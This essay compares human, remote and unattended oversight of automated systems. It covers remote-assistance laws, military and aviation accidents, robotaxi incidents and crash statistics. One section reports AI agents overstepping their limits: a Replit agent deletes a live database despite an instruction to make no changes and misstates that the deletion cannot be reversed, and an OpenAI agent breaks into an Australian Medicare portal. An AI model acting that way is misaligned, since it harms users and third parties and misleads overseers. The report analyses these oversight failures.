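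By July lawmakers had dropped the ratio and instead required enough staff to respond immediately to every request, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). This is a better rule for help on request because it regulates the wait for a response, and the number of staff follows from that. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2028. The final text makes an exception when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the connection, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). A blackout that also disabled the mobile network might therefore be exempt, even though many cars would need help at that time.

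The California law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a suitable licence, but doesn't apply these rules to assistants who only advise, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines. It also requires companies to send the state quarterly data on stranded cars and response times, which is useful but doesn't include the request rate that Markey wanted.

Senator Edward J. Markey urged federal regulators to investigate and promised a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, delays in the remote connection, and reporting, according to a 2026 statement from his office. The bill doesn't seem to have appeared yet. A separate House bill on driverless commercial vehicles would require remote drivers, assistants and dispatchers to be in the United States and would limit working hours for some of them, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. The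 House bill passed committee 62 to 2 in May 2026 and was then awaiting a full House vote, according to the Office of Congressman Fong.

Washington, DC, is still considering a ratio of cars to remote operators. A revised bill would let a city agency set the ratio and limit the operators' hours, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. An agency could at least adjust the ratio as the cars improve, which is harder to do when the number is written into law.

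### What distance is good for

A control room makes it easier to keep staff rested. May Mobility's assistants take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work, and Waymo's can log out when tired while the system passes their requests to somebody else. A driver in traffic can't do either. But companies don't have to use this advantage, and Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night. Waymo's overseas staff may have a benefit that Markey didn't consider, because those in Manila can cover California's night during their own day.

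Remote staff can also specialise. Waymo sends each request to somebody certified for that kind of problem, and a senior team deals with collisions and the police. Someone alone in a vehicle has to be competent at everything, including tasks that come up once in ten years. But specialisation depends on the vehicle being able to wait. A Level 3 car also requests help, but it has to hand over control within seconds to whoever is in the driver's seat.

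Companies can record everything a remote assistant sees and does, which is harder with a driver glancing in a mirror. May Mobility records its assistants' screens and turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. Motional uses its assistants' decisions to train its driving software. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The drop suggests that the cars learned to handle one common problem, though it doesn't show that the total number of requests fell. Remote assistants can therefore provide some of the corrections that make a human in the car valuable.

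Finally, a distant supervisor is in no physical danger. This should make it easier to think clearly in an emergency, and it removes the temptation to protect oneself at someone else's expense, but it also removes a strong reason to pay attention. Physical safety does not prevent distress. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found in 2013 that American Air Force drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as the force's pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience.

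## What accidents does each arrangement produce?

Serious accidents have happened with a person at the machine's controls, with a person in a distant control room, and with nobody able to act in time. The best-documented cases are those that killed people or led to an official inquiry, so they help explain how each arrangement fails but are poor evidence of how often it does.

### Vincennes and Patriot

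On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards them and speeding up.

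An operator had also picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment set to the airport's position while the airliner flew on. Once the crew labelled the contact an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that label. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

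Some people doubted the label. One officer on the *Vincennes* called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain of a nearby frigate later wrote that he had judged it no threat. But the large screens in front of the *Vincennes*'s captain didn't show altitude, so he relied on someone to read it aloud from a small display.

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews trusted the system when it was wrong. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't respond to the battery's identification signal, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry listed several causes, including overly broad criteria for classifying such missiles, a battery with no link to the wider command network, and training that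 hadn't covered false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* reports that a commander ordered the launchers made ready, and they fired because the system was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot faced nine missile attacks amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If it had misclassified only one flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control.

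### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet while the captain was resting. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched off the protection that normally stops a pilot from causing a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift to hold the aircraft up. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

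Both pilots in the cockpit could have recognised the stall from the warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning later became misleading because the computers treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced it. It stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The captain returned after about a minute and a half and didn't identify the problem either.

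The French accident investigation bureau concluded in 2012 that the crew never understood they had stalled, and that pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The probes had failed for less than a minute. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and flown on safely, so the handover was survivable, but it left these pilots very little time to work out a task they had not practised.

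### Drivers who weren't watching

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and Uber's software waited a second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms.

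The safety driver was looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. At about 44 mph, the car covered roughly 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds. An attentive driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds could have stopped in roughly 60 metres, but it was dark, and a person might have seen her later than the sensors did.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and the lack of an adequate way to deal with their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed the person best placed to notice the driver using a phone. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reports that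 in June of that year a Waymo test driver fell asleep, accidentally switched off the self-driving software and crashed.

Ordinary owners have made the same mistake. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and closed the case in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. NHTSA had data on how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. In 59 of those, a driver could have seen it for at least five seconds, or 145 metres at 65 mph.

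NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it allowed them to do, and that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of it and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled over two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because crashes had continued.

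### Errors at the remote console

On 25 April 2006 the American border agency's Predator B drone was flying near Nogales, Arizona, when its pilot's console froze. The pilot moved to the second console in the ground station, which a colleague had been using to run the camera. The two consoles were nearly identical, but a lever that adjusted the camera's iris on one controlled the engine's fuel on the other. When the pilot transferred control, the lever was set to cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

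Without its engine, the drone began to shut down electrical equipment, including its satellite link, to save its battery. The pilot didn't realise the engine had stopped. He switched off the ground transmitter to make the drone start its lost-link procedure, in which it was supposed to climb and circle until contact returned. It couldn't climb without power, so it glided down and crashed without injuring anyone.

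The pilot could have prevented the accident by following the checklist for changing consoles, which required matching the levers first. The NTSB named the failure to follow the checklist as the probable cause and also cited the absence of an instructor from the control room. Poor oversight by the operating agency contributed to the accident, and the consoles had frozen many times before. The NTSB recommended clearer warnings of engine failure. A pilot aboard would have felt and heard the engine fail at once.

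In 2010 the FAA, the aviation regulator, told Congress that the border agency's drones had 52.7 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, over seven times the rate for private and other small crewed aircraft. That figure comes from only three accidents in 5,688 flight hours, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 154 per 100,000 hours.

The military figures are more reliable because military drones have flown far more. The Washington Post's *When Drones Fall From the Sky* (2014) counted more than 400 crashes of large American military drones since 2001, none of which killed anyone. It also gave the Air Force's rates for the most serious accidents, then defined as those that destroyed an aircraft or did at least $2 million of damage.

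| Aircraft | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| Predator, first dozen years | 13.7 |
| Predator, from 2009 | 4.79 |
| Reaper, about 2009–2013 | 3.17 |
| F-16 fighter, same period | 1.96 |
| F-15 fighter, same period | 1.47 |

The later Predator had about two and a half times as many serious accidents per flight hour as the F-16. The gap per flight is much wider because Predator flights last much longer. If a Predator flight lasts 20 hours and an F-16 flight lasts two, the Predator has a serious accident about once in 1,000 flights and the F-16 about once in 25,500.

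Remote control explains only some of this difference. The Predator was a cheap aircraft with one engine and few backup systems, and its owners could accept losing it because nobody was aboard. Fighters also do more dangerous flying. The Predator still had a remote pilot and a link delay after 2009, so the fall from 13.7 to 4.79 suggests that inexperience mattered a lot.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

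Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent its remote assistance service a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, including the one behind the Waymo, also passed the bus illegally, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

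The car was already doing the right thing when the assistant intervened. Uber's car needed a human to correct it, but this one only had to wait for the bus to leave, which would have taken perhaps a minute. When one answer is much more dangerous than the other, a single click may not be enough to act on. A second assistant could help, but not if both were looking at the same unclear picture.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited the case as a reason to doubt the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The assistant was in the United States, so a rule against overseas staff wouldn't have prevented the incident. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

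Remote staff can do little about a collision that happens in a second or two. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that a remote assistant in the same Michigan city called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise's driverless taxi had even less human backup in its worst accident. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software classified this as a side collision, so the car pulled over, its usual response. As it did, it dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph, and seriously injured her.

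Engineers generally want a Level 4 car, which has to provide its own fallback, to pull over. Here, pulling over caused some of the woman's injuries. One of the car's cameras had recorded her legs, but the software didn't detect that she was underneath. The second movement lasted only seconds, so no remote assistant could have stopped it. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to examine the accident, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

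California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling its cars unsafe and accusing the company of withholding what had happened after the first impact. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. It later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

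Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. In the recall filing, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's fleet had driven only a few million miles without anyone in the car, so ordinary testing would probably never have exposed the fault.

### Waymo and the closed freeways

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. One car in Phoenix passed signs for a closed ramp on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

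A car that hasn't recognised a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request for help, so Waymo couldn't rely on its remote assistants to notice the problem. Road workers and any passengers could see it but had no controls. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving after both sets of events, and in the second case it met the next day. The company updated its cars' software between 16 and 29 June. It also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a closure.

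Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's copy of the filing, though news reports put the gradual return of freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on another freeway.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else and said the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. To return, it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Until then, it can only test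 on California's freeways, again with a trained employee in the car.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars share their software, so a defect that shows up in three cars, a tiny fraction of the fleet, can be present in all of them. Its recall filing listed the defect in 100% of the 3,871 affected cars. Human drivers don't share faults in this way, and no state would close its freeways to thousands of them because three had ignored some cones.

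Suppose 1,000 people drive past a confusing closure and each has a 1% chance of entering it by mistake. On average ten will enter, and the number will usually be between 4 and 16. Now suppose 1,000 cars with identical software drive past, and there is a 1% chance that the software misreads this particular closure. The average is still ten, but 99 times out of 100 no car enters, and once they all do. Real cars arrive at different moments and see the cones from different angles, so they won't behave quite so uniformly. Still, seven cars making the same mistake in one day is much closer to the second case. Human errors can spread too, as when the driver behind the Waymo in Austin followed it past the bus.

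The same sharing lets a company correct every car at once, which is much easier than retraining as many human drivers. Waymo had done this for an earlier school-bus fault. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. This sometimes made a car waiting for a school bus classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known case to 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had the correction. Police and school officials had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions.

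| Fault | Cars affected | Correction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on while a school bus was still loading | 3,067 | New software, 5–17 November 2025 | More cars passed buses, including on 12 January 2026 after the wrong answer |
| Slowing but not stopping for some flooded lanes | All cars capable of driverless operation | Tighter weather limits and new maps, by 20 April 2026 | Waymo was still developing a permanent correction in May |
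| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, 16–29 June 2026 | Three cars entered a closure on 5 November |

A company can also correct its fleet without improving the driving. In response to the flooding fault described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall.

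A correction can also be incomplete, or fix only one of several faults that look alike from outside. Koopman wrote that the December recall hadn't fully dealt with the school-bus problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another illegal pass in Austin on 25 March, months after every car had the new software. The August release created the fault, and each correction could likewise introduce a new one across the whole fleet. Releasing software to a few cars first limits the damage only if the fault is common enough to appear in them.

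NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry after a media report about a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. A fault shared by many vehicles is easier to spot than a thousand separate faults because it keeps recurring in public.

### A deleted database and a breached portal

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people build programs by describing them. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but on the ninth day it deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him the deletion could not be reversed, but he recovered the data himself.

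Lemkin was conversing with the agent as it worked, so this was an attended session, but the agent could run the command without his approval. No official body investigated. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and said the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from live ones, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Both measures would protect users even when they weren't watching.

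The most serious case with nobody watching involved an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. At about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026, it was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

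- OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after the breach.
- It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 29 days later. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it after about 36 hours.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there were no "broader compromises" but called the incident "obviously unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

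For nearly three months, Services Australia didn't know that its portal had a vulnerability that somebody else might also find. OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions from the start, but no person had read it. The company discovered the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A person checking one run a minute nonstop would need about 1,900 years to get through a billion, so only another program could have flagged the breach in time.

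Reporting a problem late is a separate failure from intervening late. Someone could have told the agency within days, even though nobody could have taken over from the agent within seconds. Waymo's safety committee met the day after seven of its cars entered the closed lanes. Waymo's accidents happen in public, where police, passengers and other drivers can report them, whereas a website's owner may not notice anything unusual.

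### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports 841 fewer injury crashes, with 93% fewer involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

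If the 841 avoided crashes are 82% of what human drivers would have had, the human total would be about 1,026, and Waymo's cars had about 185. That is 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 3.8 for human drivers.

The human figure is an estimate, because many crashes never reach the police. Carscoops cites estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes, while robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones, and concludes that Waymo is probably safer than its figures suggest. That follows only if the comparison hasn't already allowed for unreported crashes. Waymo's advantage is large either way. The true reduction would be about 88% if the comparison made no allowance, or about 73% if it made one and shouldn't have.

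Bryan Reimer of MIT also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the total mixes many versions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). This mixing matters most for rare faults. At 4 million miles a week, a release used for six weeks covers 24 million miles and would have about 16 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate. Engineers would notice if that number doubled, but not if the release made a once-in-100-million-miles accident ten times as likely.

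Reimer also thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people before the public will accept their expansion. An 82% reduction makes injury crashes between five and six times rarer, which is less than one order of magnitude, though the reduction in serious injuries is 20-fold.

Local data that Waymo didn't compile show a similar pattern. The California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Dashboard, which Matthew Raifman and colleagues built from government records, shows that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that its crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026, though the 2023 rate probably comes from very few miles. Of the 186 crashes in the county in 2026 through early October, more than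 80% caused no apparent injury, and in 82 the Waymo was standing still. Specialists cautioned that the evidence is still limited and comes from restricted operating areas.

The "comparable human drivers" include drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober, experienced driver in a new car does better than that average, so Waymo's lead over such a driver is smaller, though these figures don't show by how much. The average is still a sensible comparison for policy, since a robotaxi replaces whoever would otherwise have driven.

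Crash rates also leave out near misses. Waymo's crash count doesn't include the construction-zone entries or the 12 citations for passing school buses, because nobody was hit. Regulators still have to act on such events, since the danger would show up in injury statistics only after a child or a road worker was hurt.

### Supervised miles and driverless miles

We can't tell from published accident rates whether a car with an attentive owner is safer than one with nobody in the driver's seat, because the rates differ in almost every respect that matters.

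| | Waymo, driverless | Tesla's FSD, supervised by owners |
|---|---|---|
| Where the miles are | Mapped parts of certain cities, mostly on surface streets | Wherever owners choose to switch it on, including long highway trips |
| Who avoids the crashes | The car | The car and the driver together |
| Crashes that federal rules require companies to report | Also those with only minor damage, above $1,000 | Mainly those with a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or an injured pedestrian or cyclist |
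| Who calculates the published rate | Waymo | Tesla |

Differences in the roads that systems drive on can be enough to reverse a comparison of their crash rates. Suppose two systems are equally good, each with one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets. If owners use the first on highways for 80% of its miles and in cities for the rest, it has 1.6 crashes per million miles overall. If the second drives only in cities, it has four and looks two and a half times as dangerous.

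Companies may also fail to learn about crashes in cars they have sold. NHTSA noted in its Autopilot review that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag. Waymo owns its cars and can inspect them for even minor damage. Crash counts also depend on how recently the system must have been on. Tesla includes crashes in which its software was on within five seconds of the impact, while the federal reporting rules use 30 seconds, which includes more cases where the driver took over late.

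Tesla's Robotaxis would be fairer to compare with Waymo's cars, since both carry passengers in cities and fall under the same federal reporting rules. Ten million miles should produce about 38 injury crashes at the human rate and seven at Waymo's, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. But Tesla hasn't said how many of its ten million "autonomous" miles had a person watching.
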